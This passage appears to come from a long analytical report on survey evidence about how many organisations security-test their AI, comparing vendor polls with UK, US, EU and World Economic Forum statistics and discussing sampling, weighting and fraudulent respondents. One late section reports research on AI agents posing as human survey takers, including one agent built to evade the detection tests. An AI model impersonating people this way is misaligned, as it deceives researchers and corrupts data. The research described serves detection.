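Tenable's survey, with 1,025 respondents, is more than three times the size of Pentera's or HackerOne's. Campus Technology's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025) lists AI-specific security testing (26%) alongside safeguards such as classifying and encrypting AI data (22%). Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* (2025) gives red teaming as an example of such testing, so Tenable's item is fairly close to formal security testing. A questionnaire or monitoring tool would satisfy it less easily than it would satisfy HackerOne's "formally test".

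The meaning of the 26% depends on who answered the question. Tenable's *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) reports that 55% of organisations already use AI and another 34% are trying it out, which leaves 11% doing neither. If the 26% is a share of all 1,025 respondents, the other 74% includes the 11% with no AI to test. The rate among organisations using or piloting AI would then be about 29%. If every organisation that tests also had AI in active use, the rate among active users would be as high as 47%. If only active users answered the question, the rate among them is 26%.

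The same survey's figure for AI-related breaches, 34%, applies only to organisations with AI workloads. Campus Technology takes these to be the 55% with AI in active use, which would put the share at about 19% of the whole sample. Tenable's own article gives the 34% straight after the 89% who use or pilot AI and omits the restriction, so a reader would probably apply it to the whole 89%.

Similarly, Applause's 33% for red teaming may be a share of all organisations surveyed, including those that weren't building AI applications or features. ITPro reports that 70% of the developers in the survey were building them, so the rate among organisations that were could be as high as 47%.

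ITPro's article opens by treating the 33% as the share of organisations that use "adequate testing practices", but the same survey found other kinds of testing to be more common. Human testers graded prompts and responses at 61% of organisations, checked the user experience at 57% and tested accessibility at 54%. A firm that does all three could truthfully say that it tests its AI, even if it does no security testing.

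### Assessments and protections

SandboxAQ's survey comes closest to covering production systems. Of its 102 respondents, 79% said their organisations run AI in production and 28% (about 29 people) said they had carried out a full security assessment focused on AI. At least 51% of the organisations (79 minus 28), and possibly as many as 72%, therefore had AI in production without a full assessment. Even a random sample of that size would give the 28% figure a margin of error of about 9 points.

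A company can complete an assessment without testing anything, for example by having a consultant review its AI policies, interview its developers and write up the risks. Another company might have spent a month attacking its one important agent and still answer that it had not done a "full" assessment, because nobody had looked at its other systems. The share of firms that had formally tested at least one AI system could therefore be above or below 28%.

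Some descriptions of the survey's 6% figure depart from its original meaning. Help Net Security gives it as the share of organisations with AI-native security protections across both their IT and their AI systems. BetaNews' headline, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, omits that condition. Marc Manzano, who runs SandboxAQ's cybersecurity group, made a broader claim, telling Help Net Security that only 6% had "any kind of AI security controls". A company that used AI-native tools to protect all its AI systems but none of its other IT would have some AI security controls, but it would fall outside the 6% as originally described. The 6% represents about six people and measures defences rather than testing.

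### One respondent in education

Kiteworks' sector brief, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, reports that 6% of education organisations do AI red-teaming, compared with 24% across the whole survey. Only 17 of the 225 respondents worked in education, so the 6% represents a single respondent (1 of 17 is 5.9%).

The figure is weak evidence about schools and universities because it comes from only 17 people. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 29%, which includes the overall rate of 24%. If education bodies red-teamed their AI as often as everyone else, a group of 17 would still contain at most one red-teamer about 6% of the time. Kiteworks covered ten industries and dozens of security measures, so a few results that low would occur by chance.

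Kiteworks nonetheless writes that 94% of institutions have never conducted red-team testing, and predicts harm to students as a result. The 94% represents sixteen respondents, and the brief's 6% figures for privacy impact assessments and for how regularly organisations red-team each represent one.

THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* has a headline saying that only 6% of student-facing systems are tested, although its first sentence correctly refers to 6% of education organisations. Kiteworks did not ask what share of its AI systems each organisation had tested. For example, the one respondent who reported red-teaming might work at a university with fifty AI systems, and the other sixteen at schools with two each. Coverage across the group would then be 61% (50 of 82 systems) if the university had tested all of its systems, and about 1% if it had tested only one.

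A second problem with THE Journal's article is that its percentages can't come from a group of 17. It reports that 84% of education organisations lack AI anomaly detection, 79% lack limits on what agents are authorised to do, 74% lack network isolation and 68% lack a quick way to shut an agent down. But 14 out of 17 is 82% and 15 out of 17 is 88%, so 84% is impossible, and the other three figures fail in the same way. All four fit a group of 19 (16, 15, 14 and 13 people), so they may describe different respondents. Kiteworks discloses that it analysed the data with AI and produced the report with AI assistance, and it warns that this can introduce errors, but it is unclear whether that caused the mismatch.

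The 24% for all 225 respondents is more useful. Kiteworks also splits the sample by whether the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, affects the organisation. Among organisations it doesn't affect, 16% had red-teamed their AI. Kiteworks puts these organisations 22 to 33 points behind the rest on every major AI control, which implies that 38% to 49% of the others had done so. The Act may have led those others to test more, but firms that operate in Europe as well as elsewhere are also likely to be bigger and have more lawyers, so they might have tested more anyway. Either way, a survey's result will depend on how many such firms it includes.

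### Figures that answer another question

SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% use AI in red team work, up from 33% a year earlier. The figure counts security staff who use AI as a tool for attacking systems of any kind, including those without AI. The institute's announcement describes the increase as red teaming moving "from minority to majority practice in a single year", which readers could easily misread as meaning that most organisations now red-team their AI.

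The word "testing" is similarly ambiguous in a second CSA survey, which Google financed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) collected 300 responses from IT and security professionals that summer. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, 48% were already testing AI and 44% planned to, but this meant trying it out as a security tool, not checking AI systems for security flaws.

In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. These tests check whether staff can stop a system, so a company could pass them even if its chatbot followed any stranger's instructions. The 12% figure probably underestimates how many organisations have such a process, because many respondents didn't know. In ISACA's *Global survey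 of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 39% said they didn't know whether a documented process existed.

In a separate ISACA survey, 71% of organisations had run no AI incident response exercises, according to *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026). Such exercises would include practice for AI-enabled phishing and fraud, where the AI may again belong to the attacker. The finding is a good reason to worry about how firms would cope with an attack, but it doesn't show how many have looked for the weaknesses that would let one succeed.

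The 32% figure from Synack, a penetration-testing company, and the analyst firm Omdia concerns the whole attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach, including servers, websites and employee accounts. It is not directly comparable with SandboxAQ's 28% and Applause's 33%, because a firm's rate for AI alone could be much higher or lower.

### What the comparable answers have in common

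Five surveys give figures on whether organisations test or assess their own AI for security: 24% (Kiteworks), 26% (Tenable), 28% (SandboxAQ), 33% (Applause) and 52% (Pentera, whose question was about penetration testers). In another survey, covered by CIO Influence, one-third of organisations regularly assess the security of their AI or language-model deployments.

The three lowest figures are statistically indistinguishable. If the samples were random, their margins of error would be about 6, 3 and 9 points. The close match doesn't mean much, because red-teaming, AI-specific testing and a full assessment are different things. Still, three sponsors with different samples and products all found that roughly a quarter of organisations had taken a step specifically to secure their AI.

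Company size may explain some of the difference between Pentera's 52% and Kiteworks' 24%, because Pentera surveyed only organisations with at least 3,000 employees, while 97% of Kiteworks' respondents came from organisations with 1,000 or more. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it can't be due to a rise in testing over time because both companies collected their answers in the same quarter. The AI Act can't explain it either, because Pentera surveyed only US organisations, which Kiteworks found to be mostly unaffected by the Act.

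The surveys' wording probably explains more of the difference. A penetration tester might check the server and login page behind a company's chatbot but never send the chatbot a hostile prompt. The company could then truthfully tell Pentera that it directs testers at its AI ecosystem and tell Kiteworks that it does no AI red-teaming. The two results would then be consistent if about half of large firms include AI somewhere in a conventional penetration test and about half of those also test how the AI responds to attacks.

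HackerOne's 66% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It counts only firms that test most of their AI systems, which should be rarer than testing any of them. But HackerOne's screening of respondents and its loose definition of testing probably both raised the figure.

HackerOne is also the only one of these sponsors whose figure concerns the share of systems tested. The others counted organisations that do any testing of a given kind, a measure that favours firms with many systems. If each AI system had a 10% chance of being tested, independently of the others, 65% of firms with ten systems would have tested at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Those firms could all answer yes to Pentera's question even though about 85% of their AI systems would be untested.

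Three of the surveys allow a rough comparison of AI use with testing. In Pentera's sample, every organisation had some AI and 48% did not direct penetration testers at it. In SandboxAQ's, at least 51% had AI in production without a full assessment. In Tenable's, at least 29% had AI in active use without AI-specific security testing (55% using AI minus 26% testing it), and the share would be 41% if only active users answered the testing question. Depending on the survey, at least 30% to 50% of organisations, roughly, were using AI that they had not checked in the way the survey asked about. Like HackerOne's figures, each comparison covers a single date, so none shows whether testing is falling behind.

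## Government and repeated surveys

Government statisticians repeat their questions from year to year and draw better samples than vendors, but they mostly ask whether firms use AI, not whether anyone has checked its security. The World Economic Forum has published figures on such checks for two years running, and they suggest improvement.

### How fast AI use is spreading

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It rotates through a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau has changed the question twice (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The results under the first wording come from *AI and Employment*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026). The later results come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the fortnightly figures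 by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied.

| Wording in use | What the question asked about | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% at the start, about 10% at the end |
| From 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at the start, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", given as the new name for AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

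Reported AI use grew nearly sevenfold in three years, from the first figure to the last, but part of that increase comes from the new wording. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. The second could truthfully have answered no until November 2025 and yes afterwards. The October 2026 change, which the Bureau made because of an executive order, seems to have had little effect so far.

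Growth within each wording is still fast. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts it at 68% for the year to September 2025 under the first wording. Under the second, the share rose by 42% in 46 weeks. Firms have also predicted their own adoption accurately. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI by mid-year, and the share in June matched (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives a forecast of 22% for mid-2026, and the actual figure in late June was 21.7%.

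AI use varies a lot by firm size and sector. Willison's chart shows 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI by October 2026, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives spring 2026 figures of 39.7% for the information sector and around 14% for retail.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, counts only enterprises with ten or more employees. The share using AI rose only slightly from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*. The share varies widely by country. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives 9.3% for Cyprus in 2025, when Finland was at 38%. Finland had reached 55% by spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial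 intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) cites an Office for National Statistics estimate that 16% of UK businesses had adopted at least one AI technology in April 2023. In DSIT's own annual security survey in late 2025, 21% of businesses said they had adopted some AI tools. The figures come from different surveys, so they give only a rough idea of growth.

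These percentages depend heavily on which firms are counted and how they are weighted, so a vendor can find a high or a low adoption figure to cite. The Census working paper found that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when it weighted firms by employment, because big employers use AI more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia.

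### Firms and systems

All these statistics count firms, so a bank that goes from one AI system to fifty counts once in both years. The number of systems that someone would need to test is:

AI systems = number of firms × share using AI × average systems per firm using AI

If the share of firms using AI rises by 42% and the average firm using AI goes from two systems to four, the total number of systems in use rises by 184%, but official statistics would show only the 42% increase.

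DSIT's 2024 survey came slightly closer to counting systems. Of the firms using AI, 64% used one of five types of AI technology, 22% used two, and 14% used three or more. But a firm with a dozen chatbots would be counted as using only one type. The Census Bureau now also asks about AI use in 15 business functions, such as finance and customer service, which is nearer to a list of uses, although a firm may use one product for several functions or several products for one.

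Most of the large firms in the vendor surveys already use AI, so the growth that matters for their security teams is in the number of AI systems each firm runs. In HackerOne's survey, 94% of respondents reported running more AI systems than a year earlier, and a count of firms using AI would miss almost all of that growth. The official figures therefore probably understate how fast the work of testing is growing, at least at large firms.

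### What UK firms do about AI risks

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers AI use and security, and uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, 96% of them by telephone. It drew firms at random from a commercial database and asked to speak to the senior person most responsible for cyber security. It called each firm at least seven times unless it first got an interview, a refusal or evidence that the firm was ineligible.

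Ipsos deliberately approached a disproportionate number of large firms, then weighted the answers to match the UK's mix of sizes, sectors and regions. The survey leaves out sole traders and all public bodies except schools, colleges and universities, whose results DSIT publishes separately.

Random selection doesn't correct for firms that decline to take part. Ipsos got interviews from 7% of the businesses it tried, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible records. The margins of error for the whole business sample, from 1.6 to 2.6 points, account only for chance variation in sampling. Still, firms interested in AI security couldn't volunteer for the survey, and Ipsos didn't restrict it to firms with a security team. In firms with fewer than ten employees, the respondent was often the owner or chief executive, and only 3% of respondents had an IT job.

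The AI questions were new in this edition. Ipsos asked which of several statements best described the firm's use of AI tools "at any level and for any task", including products such as ChatGPT and Copilot as well as tools that the firm was developing. The answers were:

| Answer | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% |
| In the process of adopting AI, including piloting | 4% |
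| Actively considering it | 6% |
| May adopt it, but have no active plans | 19% |
| AI is not relevant to the organisation | 45% |
| Not aware of AI | 2% |
| Don't know | 2% |

Adoption was 39% among medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 45% among large ones. The large-firm figure is based on 155 interviews, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

Only the 31% who gave one of the first three answers were then asked whether their organisation has specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Of these, 24% said yes, 38% said no but that they might introduce some within twelve months, and 31% said no and that they had no plans to. DSIT describes the 38% as "planning" to introduce them, although the wording of the answer they chose was only "may". The 24% has a larger margin of error, about 4 points, because the question went to a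 minority of the sample. The AI section of the report does not break down the 24% by organisation size.

A firm can have an AI security practice without having tested anything. When DSIT asked firms in 2024 what their AI security practices were or would be, 27% mentioned firewalls and 19% mentioned not sharing personal data with third parties. Others named passwords, usage policies or an outside provider, and 29% didn't know. Security testing does not appear among the published answers. A company that tells staff not to paste customer records into ChatGPT has a sensible practice and would count towards the 24% without having looked for any weaknesses.

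The Breaches Survey covers penetration testing, though not of AI in particular. Only 13% of all businesses had done any in the previous twelve months. Even if all of them had adopted AI, another 8% of businesses (21% minus 13%) had adopted it without running any kind of penetration test in that time. That is about 38% of adopters, before allowing for sampling error. The true share is probably higher, because some of the firms that ran tests don't use AI.

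This minimum is more informative about testing than the 24%, and it comes from a better sample than any vendor's. Those firms were not necessarily all negligent. A plumbing company that uses a supplier's chatbot to draft invoices may have nothing of its own that justifies hiring a penetration tester.

In *News reaction UK cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk*, the security company NCC Group interprets the new AI results as a sign that "adoption is beginning to outpace security readiness". The results show that readiness is low, but they can't yet show how it is changing relative to adoption, because both AI questions were new in this edition and there are no earlier answers to compare.

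### Why 40% and 24% do not prove a fall

For DSIT's 2024 survey, IFF Research telephoned businesses in January and February and completed 350 interviews with firms that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 current users, 40% had some cyber security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. The drop from 40% to the later survey's 24% may not reflect a real decline, because the two surveys reached different kinds of firm and put the question to different groups within their samples.

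IFF Research aimed for equal numbers of interviews from seven industry groups, which DSIT chose because AI use was likely to be high or because an attack could do particular harm to society. Firms with at least 50 employees made up 30% of the interviews but about 3% of UK businesses with employees. DSIT considered weighting the answers to correct this but decided that 350 interviews were too few, and it warned that the results don't represent the business population.

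The published figures are enough for a rough correction for size. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 31% of AI users had specific practices. Those firms made up 39% of all the interviews. If they also made up 39% of the AI users, the rate among larger firms must have been about 46% to give 40% overall. But firms with fewer than ten employees are 81% of UK businesses with employees, so with the right mix of sizes:

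0.81 × 31% + 0.19 × 46% ≈ 34%

Firm size alone therefore accounts for about 6 of the 16 points. This adjustment slightly overcorrects, because larger firms are more likely to use AI and so make up more than 19% of users.

The 2024 sample was also unusually careful about security in general. A third of its firms had carried out penetration testing, compared with 11% in the Breaches Survey for 2023, and 48% had done a vulnerability audit, compared with 15%. Firm size again explains some of the difference. But firms with AI practices were also more likely to have a formal security policy (87%, against 72% of the whole sample), so a sample with more careful firms will include more firms with AI practices. Correcting for this as well might lower the 34% further.

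The later figure needs a correction in the other direction. The 40% describes firms that were using AI, whereas the 24% includes firms that were only considering it, many of which would have had no reason to write rules for tools they didn't own. Since 24% of 31% is 7.4%, that is the share of all businesses that both had AI practices and were using, adopting or considering AI. If all of them had already adopted AI:

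highest possible rate among adopters = 7.4% / 21% ≈ 35%

The 2024 survey counted pilots as current use. If the 4% of firms in the process of adopting AI were also counted as users, the maximum would fall to about 30%. If firms in the process of adopting or considering AI were instead half as likely to have practices as firms already using it, the rate among firms already using AI would be 29%.

After these corrections, the figures are roughly 34% in early 2024 and about 29% to 35% in late 2025. Even a random sample of 239 users would have a margin of error of 6 points. The data are consistent with a moderate fall, no change or a slight rise.

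The answer options differed as well. In 2024 respondents could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2025 there were two versions of no, including one for firms that might introduce practices within a year. A manager with a half-finished AI policy might have answered yes in 2024, when the alternative was a flat no, and chosen the softer no in 2025. This would lower the 2025 figure even if firms' practices had not changed.

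Even a genuine fall in the rate could happen without any business dropping its security practices. Suppose 16% of businesses used AI and 34% of those had such practices. If adoption then rose to 21% and none of the new users had any, the rate among users would drop to 26% even though every original user had kept its practices. New users may well be less prepared, in which case the spread of AI to ordinary firms would lower the rate.

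### From 37% to 64%

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. In the latter, 40% of organisations review their tools periodically, 24% assess them once, and roughly a third have no process.

The forum published the 2026 edition on 12 January, so its answers must come from about the same time as the UK's 24%. The 40-point difference between the two figures is largely due to who answered. According to AB magazine, a publication for accountants, the forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders from 92 countries. In its comparisons by size, the forum describes employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, whereas most UK businesses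 have fewer than ten.

A sample like that is a poor guide to the typical firm, but it could still show a trend if similar people answered each year. The forum compares the two years' totals rather than tracking the same organisations, so some of the rise could come from a change in who responded.

Chance can't explain the 27-point difference. If the respondents had been random samples, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 10 points, even with only 100 respondents in 2025.

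A different mix could explain more. Suppose that some organisations are well prepared and others are not, and that neither group changed between the two surveys. The overall rate would then rise only if the well-prepared group made up more of the sample, and the necessary shift is:

change in the group's share of the sample = 27 points / difference between the two groups' rates

The largest difference Kiteworks found on any major AI control between organisations affected by the EU's AI Act and the rest was 33 points, which gives an idea of how large a gap between well-prepared and other respondents is realistic. With a 33-point gap, the well-prepared group's share of respondents would have to grow by 82 percentage points, for example from 10% to 92%, to explain the whole rise. With a 60-point gap, the share would have to grow by 45 points, which would still be a drastic change for one survey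 in one year. A more ordinary shift of 20 points, with a 33-point gap, would add just under 7 points, or about a quarter of the rise.

A changed sample could therefore explain part of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it. Several differences could add up, however. If the 2026 edition included more large companies and more regulated industries than the previous one, both changes would raise the figure.

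The meaning of "process" is a more serious problem. The 64% combines organisations that review their tools periodically (40%) with those that assess a tool only once. If respondents in 2025 were asked simply whether a process existed, some whose organisations had made one-off checks may have said no, because they didn't think of a single check as a process. In the extreme case, only those with periodic reviews would have said yes in 2025, and the fair comparison would be 37% with 40%, a rise small enough to be chance. The real improvement probably lies between 3 and 27 points. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since many people would call a mandatory check before launch a process even if nobody repeats it.

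DSIT also warns, in its technical report on the Breaches Survey, that organisations may present themselves favourably when asked about cyber security. A constant bias would not affect the change between the two years, but the pressure to claim an AI security process has probably grown as the subject has become more prominent.

A supplier questionnaire would also count as an assessment, so the 64% may include organisations that do no security testing. The 24% that assess a tool only once are relying on results that go out of date.

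### Is the gap widening?

The vendors claim that the gap is widening, which could mean that organisations check a shrinking share of their AI. The forum's series is weak evidence against this, since even its least favourable reading shows a small rise in the share of organisations with a process for checking AI. The UK surveys are inconclusive on this point.

The claim could also mean that the number of organisations using unchecked AI is growing, which is possible even while the share that check it rises. Eurostat's adoption figures for 2024 and 2025 can be combined with the forum's rates to see how this works. EU firms are much less prepared than the forum's respondents, in all likelihood, so only the direction of the result is of interest:

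before: 13.5% of firms using AI × 63% without a process ≈ 8.5% of all firms

after: 20% of firms using AI × 36% without a process ≈ 7.2% of all firms

On these figures, the number of firms using AI without a security process would have fallen by about 15%, even though AI use grew by almost half. But the forum's data can also defensibly be read as counting only periodic reviews in the second year, in which case the number would have risen by about 41%. On that reading, 60% of the 20% of firms using AI, or 12% of all firms, had no process. The number would have stayed the same if about 57% of firms using AI had a process in the second year.

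Neither calculation accounts for growth in the number of AI systems per firm. An organisation that introduced an assessment process last year and applied it to three of its ten AI tools would move from the 63% to the 64%, though most of its AI would still be unassessed. If it had also grown from ten tools to thirty over that time, it would have far more unassessed AI than before. The forum's series can show that more organisations have a policy of checking AI tools, but not that checking has kept up with the number of tools.

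The number of ordinary firms using AI without protection is likely to grow because so few have any AI practices now. Suppose the group of UK firms that use or are considering AI grows by 42%, as US adoption did under the Census Bureau's second wording. To keep the number without practices from rising, the share with them would have to increase from 24% to about 46%. More than half of the 38% who said they might introduce practices within a year would have to do so.

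Firms have followed through on their plans to adopt AI, but there is less reason to expect them to follow through on their plans to secure it. In DSIT's 2024 survey, half of the firms planning to use AI said they would have specific security practices once they started, but 40% of the firms already using it had them. These were different firms, and those planning to use AI may have become more careful as the risks became better known. If DSIT repeats both questions in the next Breaches Survey, it will have the first official measurement of whether UK firms' AI precautions are keeping pace with their use of AI.

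## How these surveys can mislead

A CISO who knows of ten AI systems and has tested seven of them will report 70% coverage. If staff also run ten systems that the CISO has never heard of, and nobody has tested those, true coverage is 35%. The answer was honest and still twice the true figure. With K for the number of systems the security team knows about and N for the number that exist:

true coverage = reported coverage × K / N

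Leaving out AI systems that the security team doesn't know about nearly always makes a firm look better tested than it is, because those systems add to the number deployed but rarely to the number tested. The exception would be a system tested without the security team's knowledge, such as a chatbot for which the marketing department bought its own test. A bigger survey doesn't correct the error, since the extra respondents also leave out systems they don't know about.

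Trends are even harder to read. Suppose the CISO spends a year looking for shadow AI, finds all ten hidden systems, shuts down four and tests two. The firm now runs 16 systems and has tested 9 of them. True coverage has risen from 35% to 56%, but reported coverage has dropped from 70% to 56%, which puts the firm below HackerOne's 61% cut-off. A competitor that never looked for hidden systems still reports 70%. If many firms improved their inventories in the same year, a repeated survey could show coverage falling while security improved. Many firms could still make that improvement, since only 55% of HackerOne's respondents said they fully track shadow AI.

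Figures on attacks have a similar problem. DSIT points out that organisations can report only the breaches they have detected, so its survey may understate the real number. A firm that starts monitoring its AI will report attacks it used to miss.

### Who takes part

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, divide the total error of a survey into three parts:

total error = sampling error + non-response error + response error

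The people a pollster contacts may differ from the whole population (sampling error), the people who reply may differ from those contacted (non-response error), and their answers may differ from the truth (response error).

Non-response can greatly distort a survey's results. For example, a vendor might invite 1,000 firms, of which 300 test most of their AI. If 20% of those 300 reply but only 10% of the other 700 do, the vendor gets 60 replies from firms that test most of their AI and 70 from the rest. It will report that 46% of firms test most of their AI, when the true figure is 30%.

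These surveys are more likely to overstate testing coverage than to understate it. A security leader who runs a testing programme has something to report, and HackerOne's screening for people involved with AI systems made such respondents more likely still. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a leader who is short of money might hope that a bleak published figure will help with the next budget request. DSIT suspects that organisations with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

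A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased. The Breaches Survey's adjusted response rate for businesses has fallen from 27% to 13% since the 2020 edition, but DSIT cites research, mostly on consumer surveys, in which response rates were often a poor guide to non-response bias. The bias arises when the decision to reply depends on what the survey measures. This probably happens more often when organisations are invited to a survey on AI security than when they are invited to a general business survey.

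### Panels and false answers

Many online surveys use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have volunteered to answer surveys, usually for payment. Pollsters find these people through sources such as banner advertisements and social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Pentera's respondents came from a business panel.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined how many people in online opt-in samples answer in good faith. Pew, a US polling organisation, surveyed 11,114 American adults in November 2024 and included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and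 6% that they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one of the four.

Some respondents say yes to almost anything. In Mercer's sample, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, while only 1% to 2% of people on randomly recruited panels did something similar in an earlier Pew study. Others choose whatever is near the top of a list of answers. Across 13 questions, moving an answer up the list raised its share by an average of 7 percentage points. A vendor that lists "91–100% of systems" first might therefore report more testing than one that starts with "none".

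The effect on a yes-or-no question depends on b, the share of bogus respondents:

reported share = (1 − b) × true share + b × share of bogus respondents who say yes

Suppose that 18% of respondents are bogus and that 80% of them say yes. A practice that 75% of genuine respondents follow would come out at 76%, but one that 6% follow would come out at 19%. A published figure of 26% would correspond to a true one of about 14%. Florêncio and Herley similarly argue that, for rare crimes, no sample size will produce an accurate estimate if there are fewer victims than people willing to give false answers.

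Mercer studied the general public. A business panel may check its members more carefully, but it also gives fraudsters more reason to join. WPXI, a US television station, describes a 2022 Pew experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Someone willing to claim that could just as easily claim to oversee AI testing at a company with revenue of $250 million.

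Fraudulent respondents can distort a trend, as YouGov, a British polling company, discovered. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, showed 12% of people attending church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents in the groups the survey had emphasised to change the key result by a few points. It explained that hard-to-reach groups have fewer genuine respondents, and that fraudsters pose as members of these groups in the hope of getting more surveys and more payments. According to Pew Research Center, the British Social Attitudes survey found no such rise. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

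The Bible Society had asked YouGov about the survey's methods but had no access to YouGov's fraud-detection tools. YouGov said the charity reported the data accurately throughout. A security vendor that buys its answers from a panel could also report them honestly and still publish false findings.

Screening questions do little to keep out fake respondents who know what to say. *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026) describes how two research firms, Op4G and Slice, paid people to pose as genuine respondents. The conspirators coached them on the screening questions and how long to spend on each survey. In later years, false data brought in about 90% of the firms' revenue.

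A market survey firm's decade-long fraud began partly because respondents who met clients' requirements were hard to find, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026). Staff often mixed real answers with fake ones, which made the damage difficult to measure. One client, the psychologist David Victorson, collected all his data again. His numbers changed slightly but his main findings stayed the same, so a contaminated sample doesn't always give the wrong answer.

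AI has made survey answers easier to fake. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, developed tests that tell AI agents from people by how they type and whether they follow instructions hidden in transparent text. Only 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed any of the five best tests, compared with 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, but the spread shows that the risk of AI answers depends heavily on where a pollster buys its sample.

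Zhang and colleagues found one agent that their tests never caught. Its designer knew the tests in advance. The agent cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. A survey that pays executives more than $6.23 would not have this protection.

Other experiments suggest that AI use by respondents will remain difficult to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily catch crude uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour worked better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use, while telling respondents not to use AI had less effect. If a survey has only tick boxes, pollsters have no typing or pasting to examine.

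Careless respondents can also create relationships between answers. Suppose that 280 of 300 respondents answer truthfully and report an average of two types of AI attack, however many testing methods they use. The other 20, about the share of habitual yes-sayers in Mercer's sample, tick every testing method and all eight types of attack on the list. If 100 of the truthful respondents use many testing methods, the average for everyone who reports many methods is:

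(100 × 2 + 20 × 8) / 120 = 3 types of attack

That is 50% more than the two types everyone else reports, even though testing and attacks are unrelated among the truthful respondents. A few respondents who ticked boxes indiscriminately could therefore have produced the link between testing methods and attacks in HackerOne's survey, which Stephens attributed to scale.

### The margin of error

For a random sample of 300, the margin of error on a figure near 50% is:

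1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

If a pollster drew 100 such samples, about 95 would give a figure within 5.7 points of the truth. But this calculation works only if the pollster knows each firm's chance of selection. Nobody knows those chances for an opt-in panel, so Mercer had to treat them as equal before adjusting the sample to match the population on age, education and other characteristics.

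With 300 respondents, the vendor that published 46% when the truth was 30% would report a margin of error of 5.6 points, and the range from about 40% to 52% would miss the truth. With 3,000 respondents, the margin would shrink to 1.8 points, and the vendor would be more confident in the same wrong answer. The margin measures only how much chance could have changed the result, so for an opt-in survey it is best read as the minimum uncertainty in the figure.

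Weighting also adds uncertainty. DSIT interviewed 2,112 businesses, but after weighting, the effective sample size for calculating margins of error is only 1,376. A vendor that weights its answers but calculates the margin from the raw number of respondents will overstate its survey's precision.

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation judged the Breaches Survey clear and impartial, but found its information on uncertainty too complex. *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) recommends that DSIT state margins of error plainly and show the size of each population beside the size of the sample. Vendors would struggle to show population sizes in their own surveys, since there is no obvious register of large companies that run AI.

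### Flattering answers and wild ones

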